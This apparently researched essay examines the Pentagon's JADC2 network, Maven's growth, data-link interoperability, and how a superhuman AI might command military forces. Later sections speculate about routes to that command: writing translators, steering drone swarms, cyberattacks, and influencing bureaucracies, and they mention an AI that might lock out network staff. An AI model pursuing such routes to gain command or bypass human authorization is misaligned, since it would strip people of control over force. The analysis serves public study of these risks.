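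GAO picked these cases as examples of programs that had run into trouble, so they can't show what share of military networks fail. They also depended on new satellites, radios and vehicles, whereas much of JADC2 is software added to equipment the services already own. If immature hardware caused the earlier failures, JADC2 ought to do better. The history is more worrying if the cause was the difficulty of getting many organisations to build to one design, because software doesn't remove that difficulty.

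The Pentagon takes an average of about 12 years to get a new weapon system to its users, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*. By that standard JADC2, at seven years, isn't unusually slow.

### The Pentagon's reply

Pentagon officials say that JADC2 was never supposed to be a single program, and there is a good argument for keeping the work in separate pieces. Future Combat Systems tied its vehicles and network together in one enormous program, and problems with critical technologies helped end all of it. With JADC2, the Air Force can drop the F-22 from a project without stopping Army or Navy work, and a command that finds useful software can adopt it without waiting for the others.

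But GAO asked for a way to tell whether the separate programs add up to the promised result, not for a single program. The Pentagon can measure that without merging the programs, just as a city can count its homes even though they were built in separate projects.

The Pentagon responded to that with capability portfolio management, in which officials oversee related programs as a group and decide how to divide money among them. It told GAO that as this process matured, the Secretary of Defense would have the information to judge whether military organisations were achieving JADC2's goals. The process was not yet fully in place for JADC2 at the time of GAO's audit. GAO accepted that it could largely satisfy the recommendation if it included clear guidance and an accurate way to track progress. The Pentagon would therefore still have to define how to measure progress, because portfolio management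 only provides officials to do the measuring.

The portfolio reform could also fix a more basic problem, if portfolio managers had enough power. A manager could then move money from a new radar to the link that makes the radar useful to another service, a change the cross-functional team can only recommend. GAO reviewed the services' new portfolio policies and found that the plans did not fully follow leading companies' practice of letting portfolio managers make such trade-offs. Some people in the services were reluctant to give managers that much power, and the Pentagon also had difficulty joining its separate processes for setting requirements, budgeting and buying. The review covered weapon programs in general, and the services were still finalising their policies, so the reform may turn out better than the drafts. Even so, a manager inside one service would have limited power over another's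 budget.

Much can remain undecided about a military network even when a single service has a defined product and plenty of money, as with the Army's Next Generation Command and Control. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for it in fiscal year 2026. Its tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on an audit from August 2026. The auditors found detailed schedules only up to fiscal year 2027 and no estimate of the total cost. Army officials expected to spend more than $1 billion on the 4th Infantry Division alone. At that price, equipping all 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, excluding the corps headquarters. The Pentagon agreed to produce a schedule and a cost estimate. According to Edwards (2026), in *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army’s Battlefield Network Modernization Effort*, it said the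 Army had already drawn up a schedule since the audit.

Even if the Army meets that goal, it would still have two years of installation left if superhuman AI arrived in 2030, and it would then have finished only its own network. The 4th Infantry Division could be using the AI well before then.

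## The case that the network is now being built quickly through software

In February 2024 the Pentagon announced a first usable version of JADC2, about six months after the deputy secretary had asked for one. The Air Force's part of the effort had given operators nothing new in about five years. On the fast view, the CDAO moved faster because it was connecting software and data that commands already had, while the Air Force was trying to connect aircraft. Officials at the CDAO and some combatant commands have made most of this case, though usually while promoting a particular piece of software rather than making a forecast about AGI.

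If the network is now being built quickly through software, JADC2's average pace over seven years is misleading, because the early years reflect an approach the Pentagon has since moved away from. If a superhuman AI arrived in 2028 or 2030, most headquarters might already be running the network. The military would then have to add the AI to that network, which is a much smaller job than building one.

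### Why shared software could spread faster

Suppose 100 military systems need to exchange data. Linking each of them directly to all the others takes 4,950 links (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and for each link two organisations may have to agree on a format. Linking each system to one shared platform takes 100 links. Adding another system then takes one new link instead of 100.

Software is also easy to copy. The Air Force has to fit its relay equipment to refuelling aircraft one by one, but once programmers have written a tool on a shared platform, a second headquarters can use it as soon as its staff have accounts and access to the data. Buying may be getting faster too. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said new contracting methods had cut the time to choose a vendor from months to less than ten days, according to ExecutiveGov.

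The shared-platform argument gives more reason to expect quick progress in data collection and planning than in sending orders to weapons. A link that carries an Army radar's track into the platform doesn't let the platform send an order to a Navy destroyer. The destroyer's own computers have to accept the message, and changing them could be as slow as the Air Force's work on its aircraft.

### A trial every three months

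The CDAO's main method is the Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE), a series of trials with live data that it restarted in 2023 and runs every three months. For each event, the CDAO picks a specific problem, and staff find new ways to combine data the military already has. If a tool works, users can keep it, and the organisers recommend it to the rest of the Pentagon.

According to GAO, the experiments cover data-sharing among combatant commands, finding and striking targets across services and domains, and data-sharing with allies. The work with combatant commands includes tools for judging risk worldwide instead of region by region. For example, moving a destroyer to the Pacific may leave a gap in the Middle East that a planner looking at only one region could miss.

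A likely reason GIDE did better than the Air Force is that it starts with existing data and tests tools on working networks. A trial can then leave something useful behind even if nobody has agreed on what JADC2 as a whole should do. Short cycles alone can't explain the difference, because the Air Force had also planned projects of four to six months.

Some of these tools have spread. Several combatant commands now use the one that shows planners what supply problems a change of plan would cause. But some of the people with the most reason to follow the experiments told GAO that awareness of them was limited.

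### What the first usable version contained

Demarest reported that the "minimum viable capability" the Pentagon announced in February 2024 connected some existing applications and data feeds. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led GIDE, said the Pentagon had delivered it to the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. He said analysts had already learned new things about competitors from the combined data, without any new programs or investments.

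That would rule out new radios, new data links or modified ships and aircraft. Officials also didn't disclose exactly where the commands were using it. The Pentagon settled JADC2's twelve functions only eight months later, so nobody could have checked the first version against them.

The six months are good evidence of how fast the Pentagon can connect software when a deputy secretary asks for it. They don't include the time spent developing the applications, and the Pentagon itself decided what would count as the minimum.

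### Targets per day

The most striking result from GIDE came from Central Command, which told GAO that the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours had risen tenfold after it adopted data-sharing and processing tools from one of the events. The starting number isn't given, so this could mean a rise from 5 to 50 or from 100 to 1,000. A tenfold increase in capacity also doesn't necessarily mean that a headquarters handles each target faster, and it doesn't increase the supply of missiles.

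The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, runs its own experiments, called Scarlet Dragon, also on a three-month cycle. Its 62 software updates in ten months average about one every five days. Corps officials described this as a 600 percent improvement in software efficiency, which is hard to interpret without knowing what they measured. The number of updates is also a poor measure of their value, as the Air Force's three software releases showed.

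The corps also told GAO that its targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and officials believed that advanced AI tools could eventually raise this to 5,000. The higher figure is a hope, and is about 90 times what the team actually did. Even in the 2026 war with Iran, where Stanley said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, the average was only about 340 a day.

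At 55 targets a day, a team working around the clock has about 26 minutes for each one, but at 5,000 a day it has only 17 seconds. Giving each of the 5,000 targets 15 minutes of one person's attention would take about 52 people on duty at all hours. Better software would therefore not be enough on its own. The corps would also need either a much larger staff or a process in which people check far less of what the software proposes.

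### Maven becomes the main platform

Much of this work now runs through the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in surveillance footage so that analysts wouldn't have to watch screens all day. The system now puts many kinds of data on a shared map, follows targets and recommends weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

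In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley turned a detection into a target with a few clicks. The system then proposed courses of action, and a user could select one and start carrying it out without opening another program. Stanley said commanders would otherwise have to look at eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September he was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. In the missile boat example, Maven would replace the four displays and the retyping between them.

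The Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for Maven in May 2024, with a ceiling of $480 million. Palantir executives said the work would begin with five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can order, so the increase reflects expected demand rather than money already spent.

The number of users has also grown quickly. Maven had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps used to restrict it to certain commands on one secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that since 1 October the whole service, including the reserves, has been able to get accounts on any network its members are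 allowed to use. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training summit. The Army has also planned to teach it, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026).

Users can also build tools on the platform quickly. During the Iran war, Transportation Command put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor and gave them 24 hours to produce a first version of whatever the staff needed. They built about 33 tools on Maven in two weeks, and about half are still in use. One sums up the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a task that had occupied four or five people for hours. All of this comes from one official's interview with DefenseScoop, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* found no independent confirmation of the number of tools.

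For AGI scenarios, the most important feature of such a platform is that it can take new AI models. NATO's version of Maven supports any model, including those of the French company Mistral and of Meta. NATO's security board has cleared that version for the alliance's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. If the American version is as flexible, the Pentagon could give a superhuman AI access to the platform's existing data and users by adding it as another model. The AI could still need permission to run on the network and to give orders.

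### The order of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record. Tom's Hardware reported that the order also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the CDAO, and made the Army responsible for the contracts.

Feinberg gave officials almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September, but let the Pentagon's research and engineering office change the dates if a task would interfere with delivering Maven to its users. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Navy officer, told DefenseScoop that the timeline seemed aggressive for a program that had grown so much so quickly. She thought Maven was growing because people liked it. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left security flaws.

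It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Eight days before it, Harper still described the transition as due by the end of the fiscal year. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) mentioned Feinberg's directive but not its completion. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't tell Vincent who was running Maven. An anonymous source said Maven's program director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, no longer held the post and several other senior jobs were empty.

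By then the CDAO had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language, so the name doesn't mean the office has superhuman AI. The Pentagon said existing programs would continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

A missed deadline wouldn't necessarily slow Maven's spread, since the number of users doubled while officials were meant to be completing the tasks. The vacancies are a bigger concern, if the source is right, because someone has to decide which data to connect next and settle disputes between commands.

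### Money and secure computers

Most of the money for expanding Maven comes from a budget line called Mission Command Applications, which covers licences, cloud computing, engineers who connect new data sources, and outside companies that build tools on the platform. The Pentagon planned to spend more than $103 million on it in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. For 2027 it requested more than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven, and it plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. The annual sums from 2027 onward are each larger than the Pentagon's request for all JADC2 activities in fiscal 2025.

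Congress hadn't settled the 2027 request by November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved a $1.1 trillion defence spending bill in June, on a party-line vote of 34 to 27, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The House passed a separate defence policy bill in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The policy bill authorises spending but doesn't provide the money. The Senate's appropriators didn't release their spending bill until November, after the fiscal year had begun.

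If Congress relies on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that generally holds programs at the previous year's level, the Maven line would stay near $240 million. This is a real possibility, since the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under one for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

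The software also needs secure computing power. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said this was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges. The Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it wants government-owned ones, along with portable computers for units in the field. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. But that request is part of a separate one-off package, and House appropriators have called the administration's reliance on such a package "risky and uncoordinated". A superhuman AI would probably need far more secure computing than Maven does now, so a shortage of data centres and chips could delay even the software route.

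### Headquarters tools and self-reported gains

Maven is growing mostly in headquarters. The 2027 request is for the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau, and the Maven money comes under an initiative for "AI-Enabled" headquarters. Only $60 million would go to a browser-based command centre for users near the fighting who have poor connections. Staff using Maven might choose the destroyer within minutes, but the ship's computers might still be unable to take the order directly, and jamming might still break the link.

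Much of the delay in the missile boat example came from retyping and telephone calls between headquarters. Software that removed those steps would save time even if the destroyer's crew still had to enter the order by hand. A headquarters tool is also enough for an AI that only advises commanders.

The evidence for the gains comes mainly from people with a stake in them. Central Command and the XVIII Airborne Corps reported their own results, and Stanley and Mazol are promoting a system their organisations are responsible for. Officials elsewhere have complained to GAO about the risk of depending on a single vendor. The number of users is better evidence than the claims about speed, because commands are unlikely to keep asking for accounts on a useless system. Still, many of the 100,000 users may only open a map or file a report.

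Pentagon officials described the current software as "fragmented deployments" in the budget documents requesting the $2 billion. They had a reason to stress the problem, since they wanted money to fix it, just as officials at conferences have a reason to stress success. But the description matches GAO's finding that commands were pursuing largely separate projects. Two headquarters could both run Maven and still lack access to each other's data.

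Whether the network is being built quickly also depends on the starting date used. The number of Maven users doubled within nine months, but Project Maven was already nearly nine years old by then. The software spread quickly after years of development, and under the Pentagon's spending plan, work to connect the separate deployments will continue until at least 2031.

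## The case that superhuman AI would not need a finished joint network

An AI directing the armed forces might not need a working joint network. The slow view and the fast view both assume it would, though they disagree about when the Pentagon will have one. JADC2's record shows how fast human organisations connect old systems to each other, but a superhuman AI could take over that work or act in ways that make most of it unnecessary.

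Part of the case comes from an argument about bottlenecks by Scott Alexander, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Speaking only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he says sceptics expect some bottlenecks to slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, and others to slow the use of AI, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If both kinds are serious, AI improves gradually over decades, as each improvement automates a little more of the economy and the results are used to improve AI further.

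*AI 2027* assumes that the research bottleneck is weaker than this, because smarter AI researchers could make better use of the same computers. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives after about a year, when the rest of the world has hardly changed. The obstacles to using AI all remain, including the incompatible systems of the Army and Navy, but a superintelligence is working on them.

On this argument, JADC2's first seven years are a poor guide to what would happen next, because nobody on the project had help from superhuman AI. That is a good reason to doubt that the old pace would continue, but it isn't enough to predict the new pace, which depends on how the AI would get around the missing network.

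### Doing the integration work

The AI could do the job that JADC2's engineers do now, but much faster. In the missile boat example, it would study the code and manuals for the Army radar and the destroyer's computers, write a translator between them, and test it. Other copies could work on hundreds of other pairs of systems at the same time. In a scenario by AI Futures Project, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder by March 2027.

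A general-purpose AI might not even need translators. It could read the four displays in the operations centre and type the boat's position into the next system, as the analyst does today. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly argues that office workers can consult a general AI much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without rebuilding anything around it.

AI would have to become much more dependable first. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, is a joint statement by three of the *AI 2027* forecasters and two of their best-known critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. None of them would be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Retyping target data between military systems is a similar task, but mistakes would have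 worse consequences.

If the AI succeeded, it would meet the first of the five conditions by making every service's data readable, and most of the fourth by putting orders into a form that ships and aircraft can use. It would still need permission to command, and the links would still have to survive enemy attack. This route also assumes that the AI can access the code, some of which is classified or belongs to contractors, and that only software is missing. If an aircraft lacked a suitable radio, a mechanic would still have to install one.

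Faster engineering also wouldn't settle which systems to connect, a question that has already delayed JADC2 by years. An AI might produce a complete plan in an afternoon, but the services would still have to agree to it and pay for it.

### Advising commanders

An AI adviser avoids some of these problems, because commanders would keep the power to issue orders and would send them over existing channels. This largely removes the fourth condition and the harder half of the third. The AI would still need formal approval to run on a classified network and enough data to give good advice. The existing channels would also have to survive an attack.

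This route assumes that commanders would quickly start relying on the AI. AI Futures Project's best evidence for that comes from doctors. Hospitals still lack good AI tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, despite the long meetings, technical staff and training involved in buying one. By contrast, the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any action by their institutions. It also cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

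A single conversation with an AI can matter more than hours of routine use. When President Trump announced tariffs in 2025, some media reports suggested that AI might have produced the rates, because four popular models recommended a similar method when asked. The government denied it, but one chatbot session would have been enough to produce them. Similarly, a general could decide to move a fleet after one conversation with an AI.

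Military officers can't adopt AI as freely as doctors can, though. A doctor can describe a treatment plan to a chatbot on a phone, but an officer can't lawfully type a ship's secret position into one. So the military would need an approved system before officers could start relying on AI in this way. Maven could be that system if the Pentagon added a superhuman model to it.

This route is slower because the AI's advice still has to pass through a chain of people before any unit acts on it.

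### Commanding new drones and robots

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks that chain of people could eventually become unnecessary. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that armies are hierarchical mainly because of the limits of human thinking. A commander can't give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, so each officer directs a few subordinates, who each direct a few more. Scharre compares this to team sports, which usually have about five to a dozen players on a side. A football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls would need a completely different kind of organisation.

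Drones could organise themselves, and 10,000 that coordinate are much more useful than 10,000 that each look for their own target. A swarm could attack from several directions at once, repair its own communications network as it lost members, and adjust to the enemy faster than human staff could. Scharre thinks the main change would be in command and control rather than in the drones themselves.

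Autonomy would also reduce the number of people needed. Scharre says there are tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine, most of them remotely controlled. At one pilot per drone, 10,000 drones need 10,000 pilots, but they would need only 100 people if each person could launch a swarm of 100. The software could also be copied at almost no cost, without the time it takes to train another pilot.

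JADC2 is supposed to carry information to a human commander and orders back out. In a swarm, much of that traffic would stay between the drones, so the AI could coordinate them without first speeding up any headquarters. With a shared data format, the first and fourth conditions would also stop being a problem within the new force. The drones could cope better with jamming too, because they could keep making decisions using short-range links.

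They would still need permission to attack. They would also need to know where friendly ships and aircraft were, so some connection to the older forces would remain. Scharre thinks some people would still have to stay near the front to control the robots, because long-range communications are hard to protect.

The new force would also need factories. Alexander's main example of fast production is Willow Run, a plant that Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Three years after the government asked for it, the plant was producing a bomber every hour. *AI 2027* assumes that if officials in the 1940s could do this in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander admits he is sceptical, although he says his colleagues have researched the question carefully.

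Alexander attributes Ford's speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and the company's existing ability to build and staff factories. A superintelligence would supply the talent. He expects investors to provide the money and fear of China to secure the government's support. An AI company could buy a carmaker for its factories, and the government could later set aside special economic zones where the AIs could build without the usual regulations. Each of these steps is possible, but the argument works only if they all happen quickly.

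Ford also had an advantage the AI might lack, since another company had already designed the bomber. The new drones would have to work together in ways that no drones yet do. The Army took a similar approach with Future Combat Systems, which failed partly because critical technologies weren't ready. A superhuman AI might solve such problems sooner, but it would still need to test physical drones in real weather.

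If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027, as in the scenario, a one-year build-up would produce a large robot force by the end of 2028. At Willow Run's pace, the build-up would take until the end of 2030, and at the Pentagon's average of about 12 years for a new weapon system, until the end of 2039. Building new forces replaces an integration delay with a production delay, whose length depends heavily on whether the government acts as if it were at war.

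Even so, the exchange could be worth making. The first thousand drones can work together before the rest are built, whereas a half-built joint network may still not reach the destroyer. A government can also order drones without getting the Army and Navy to agree on how to connect their existing equipment. But someone has to make the drones, move them to the front and maintain them, and Scharre expects these physical limits to remain. Small drones also can't do most of what a navy does. AI command of a substantial new force within one to three years is therefore more plausible than AI command of every existing force within months.

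### Acting through cyber operations

Cyber operations don't need new factories or a joint network. An AI attacking a power station's computers needs a way into them and a flaw to exploit. It doesn't have to read the Army's radar data or send an order to a ship. The first and fourth conditions therefore don't apply, nor does most of the fifth, because the attack doesn't depend on links between the services that an enemy could jam. The AI would still have to understand the networks it was attacking, and someone would still have to authorise the attack.

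Alexander expects hacking to be one of the first AI skills to matter in world politics, partly because AI is improving especially quickly at coding and hackers don't need laboratory supplies. Scharre expects AI to have faster effects in cyberspace than in physical combat. Russian cyberattacks have disabled some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges on networks with no internet connection. Its operators couldn't direct it once it was inside, so it had to act on its own.

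A superhuman attacker might still face superhuman defenders. Finding a flaw in a program is a large part of fixing it, so defenders could use AI to search their own networks before an attacker did. AI might also write software with fewer flaws. But defenders may hesitate to run an unpredictable AI on their own network, where it could lock out the staff, while attackers may be more willing to take risks. Scharre has heard good arguments on both sides. In *AI 2027*, the early cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage.

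Cyberattacks also can't do everything that armed forces do. An AI could black out a port in minutes, but Scharre thinks an exchange of missiles would still take hours and a ground invasion at least days. Cyberattacks could make AI a major participant in a war almost immediately, but they would not put it in command of the troops, ships and aircraft that JADC2 is meant to connect.

### Whether slow adoption limits powerful AI

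All four routes require people to start using the AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this step would take most of the time. They published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, and have since restated its argument. They argue that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. First, companies have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Better AI doesn't remove those limits, even if it is improving itself.

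The example of air traffic control is close to the military case. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise is obvious. The obstacle is coordination between institutions, as it often was in JADC2.

Safety is another reason for delay. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to understand and can fail in unexpected ways. A sepsis tool from the company Epic, for example, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

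AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from unusually cautious users, and that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. It points to the social network X, which released an untested update to its chatbot in 2025. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", the company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on using it. The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, the government and the military. The reply is convincing for the companies, because they have few barriers to using their own models.

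The argument is much less convincing for the military. The group's main evidence is $800 million in contracts that the Pentagon signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and the group acknowledges that it doesn't know all the details of how the military uses AI. The contracts show that the Pentagon wants AI, which was already clear from JADC2's history. Scharre estimates that the US military is "charitably five years behind the frontier of AI in adoption ...".

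He gives several reasons for the lag. Commanders have to imagine a new way of fighting, the procurement system is hard for new companies to enter, and units have to work out how to use what they receive. He points out that giving every employee a chatbot subscription doesn't transform a company. Professional identity can also slow adoption. The Air Force and the Army used basically the same drone technology from the same manufacturer. The Air Force had pilots in flight suits fly its Reapers from mock cockpits, while the Army used enlisted operators and adopted automated take-off and landing earlier.

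Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, has a similar view. In an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), he said AI's military impact depends less on the technology than on "the assimilation process". He compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Other national security leaders Pruet and colleagues interviewed also often called adoption the decisive factor.

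War could shorten the lag. Scharre says that what works on the battlefield ultimately decides how militaries change, and he quotes former deputy secretary of defense Bob Work asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse but faster decisions. Scharre still expects large-scale machine warfare to take several decades. His forecast covers the whole transition from today's forces, so it isn't a direct estimate of how long militaries would take if superhuman AI already existed. He also says that AI has repeatedly advanced faster than he expected.

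AI Futures Project also argues that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But a general might see adopting a system that wins every exercise as in his interest, so the AI wouldn't need extraordinary powers of persuasion. Persuading a service that stood to lose money or authority would be harder.

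In their joint statement, both camps accept that if AI able to do virtually everything humans can were developed and deployed within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI companies to develop such AI by automating their own research, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require a long period of feedback from real-world use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI fit to command would probably have spent years in military work already. It could then take command quite soon after it arrived, because the slow adoption would have happened first.

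## Can AI make incompatible military systems exchange data?

On the slow view, incompatible systems take years to fix. The case for bypassing the joint network depends on an AI being able to write the missing translators very quickly. Both could be partly right, because two military systems can fail to exchange data for several unrelated reasons, and better software removes only some of them.

### Where the connection fails

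In the missile boat example, the Army radar and the Navy destroyer first need a radio connection. Their radios have to use the same frequencies and the same waveform, the pattern in which a radio varies its signal to carry data. The destroyer can't receive the radar's data without a radio for the Army's network, and it can't read that data without the encryption key.

Once the ship can decrypt the signal, its computer has to divide the bits into fields. A data link's message format fixes the order and length of those fields, so a receiver that expects speed where the sender put altitude will misread the message. The US military uses many data links, each with its own digital language, according to Trimble's *USAF Takes Over DARPA’s STITCHES Data Translator*.

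Even when one military system can read another's data, the same label may mean different things in each. Suppose the Army's software labels a boat "hostile" once analysts have identified it as an enemy vessel, while the Navy's software uses "hostile" only for targets the crew may attack. If translation software copied the label unchanged, the Navy crew could take it as permission to fire on a boat that the Army had only identified.

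The two systems also have to agree on time and position, and a message would look normal even if either were wrong. A boat moving at 40 knots covers about 200 metres in ten seconds, so its reported position soon goes out of date. If the radar's setting for north is off by half a degree, a boat 40 kilometres away will appear about 350 metres from its true position.

Engineers also need to know how each system's interface works and have the right to use that knowledge. The company that built a radar, for example, may own the description of the radar's messages. The data rights the Pentagon buys determine how it can use and distribute a contractor's intellectual property (GAO, 2025). None of the five weapon programs in GAO's audit fully met Pentagon policy on planning for these rights, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Struggles to Manage Weapon System IP*.

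### One track through a gateway

A gateway is a computer that has radios and encryption keys for two data links and rewrites messages from one into the format of the other. Suppose a gateway is on the island beside the Army radar, 40 kilometres from the missile boat. The two links in this table are invented and simpler than real ones, but they show the kind of work a gateway does.

| Information | Radar's link | Ship's link | What the gateway does | What the ship loses |
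|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Metres east and north of the radar | Latitude and longitude, 17 bits each | Adds the radar's own location and rounds the result | Some precision |
| Time | Time of measurement, to a tenth of a second | No field | Moves the boat along its last known course to allow for the delay | The age of the measurement |
| Accuracy | An ellipse reaching 50 metres one way and 400 metres the other | One of a few grades | Picks "within 500 metres" | The shape of the error |
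| Identity | "Probable missile boat, 80%" | Friendly, unknown, suspect or hostile | Picks "suspect" | The type of boat and the probability |
| Track number | The Army's number | The Navy's number | Assigns a new number and remembers the match | The link to the Army's records |
| Raw radar returns | Available | No field | Drops them | The chance to recalculate the track |

A 17-bit field can hold 131,072 values. If the ship's link spreads them evenly around the equator, adjacent values are about 306 metres apart, so rounding alone can shift the boat's reported position by up to 153 metres. The change in the accuracy field is worse, because a circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 12 times the area of the radar's ellipse, and a missile sent to look for the boat would have to search all of it.

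The gateway's estimate of the boat's current position will also be wrong if the boat has turned since the last measurement, and the ship can't tell how old that measurement is. If a second gateway sends the ship the same track under a different number, one boat may look like two, or one radar's report may look like confirmation from a second radar.

The destroyer's crew would still be much better off than waiting for a telephone call, because they could put the boat on their map within seconds and point their own sensors at it. But a track that is good enough for a map may not be good enough to guide a missile, and a better translator can't fix that if the ship's format has no room for the missing data. Someone would have to change the format or send the data by another route.

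*Bridging the Interoperability Gap Using Large Language Models and STITCHES* (Garza and Quadri, 2024) describes how to feed live aircraft positions into a military simulation. Aircraft broadcast latitude and longitude as 17-bit encoded fields and altitude as a 12-bit field, while the simulation standard expects x, y and z coordinates. Software has to decode the broadcast values before it can calculate those coordinates. Both formats are public, which makes the conversion easier than it would be for most weapons.

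### Translators and common standards

The arithmetic that favours a shared platform also applies to translators. Connecting *n* systems takes up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 two-way translators if engineers write one for each pair, but only *n* adapters if every system connects to a common standard. For 100 systems, that is 4,950 translators compared with 100 adapters.

GAO says that full command and control in a contested battle, using all the available data, would require linking "hundreds of critical systems". Writing a separate translator for each pair of systems would take up to 44,850 translators for 300 systems. The real number would be lower because many pairs don't need to exchange data. Still, Tim Grayson, who ran the technology office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that worked on this problem, told Breaking Defense that many integration programs were so slow and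 expensive because people had to write and test each translation by hand.

Common standards for exchanging data between military systems tend to break up over time. Jimmy Jones, a DARPA program manager, argued in *Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain* (2019) that military systems keep changing to meet new threats. Each change pulls a system away from the standard, and engineers end up writing code by hand to connect it to other standards, or even to other versions of the same one. Slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center describe work to integrate two of the Air Force's own open architectures, one of them for electronic warfare.

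If 100 systems divide evenly among four versions of a standard, they need 100 adapters and six translators between the versions, which is still far fewer than the 4,950 translators needed to connect every pair of systems directly. The bigger difficulty is that 100 program offices have to pay for their adapters and keep them up to date, and each office gets little benefit until most of the others have done the same.

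Standards work better when one buyer can impose them on new equipment. In February 2026, an Air Force official said the service had quickly integrated A-GRA, a government-owned software architecture, onto multiple platforms in its combat drone program (ASDNews, *Air Force Validates Open Architecture, Expands Collaborative*, 2026). The official was describing his own program, but the result is plausible because the drones are new and one service is buying all of them. The result supports the idea that an AI could coordinate a new robot force more easily than the existing force.

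### Why program offices keep buying closed systems

In its 2025 audit of JADC2, GAO gave proprietary designs as one reason that weapon systems can't easily share data. Proprietary software can cause the same problem. Programs usually exchange data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. If a contractor owns the API, the government may be unable to connect other software to it or make updates. The CDAO told GAO that it had worked successfully with JADC2's vendors on this problem.

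The Pentagon has encouraged open designs for about 30 years. In an open design, components connect through widely used or government-owned interfaces, so another company can supply a replacement. US law now requires major weapon programs to use this approach as far as practicable. When GAO examined 20 recent programs, 14 reported using it to at least some extent and six did not. None of the 20 had formally compared its costs and benefits.

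Program officials have a reason to avoid open interfaces, which add to the development cost and time they are responsible for. Most of the benefit comes later, in cheaper maintenance and faster upgrades. Operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70 percent of its lifetime cost.

The Air Force planned to give the B-52 bomber's new radar an open design that could take new technology until 2050 and beyond. It then told the program to save money by using an existing radar. Officials estimated that opening up that radar's design would cost $40 million to $60 million, and decided that they couldn't afford it and that it would take too long. Test failures and other problems still delayed the radar by ten months.

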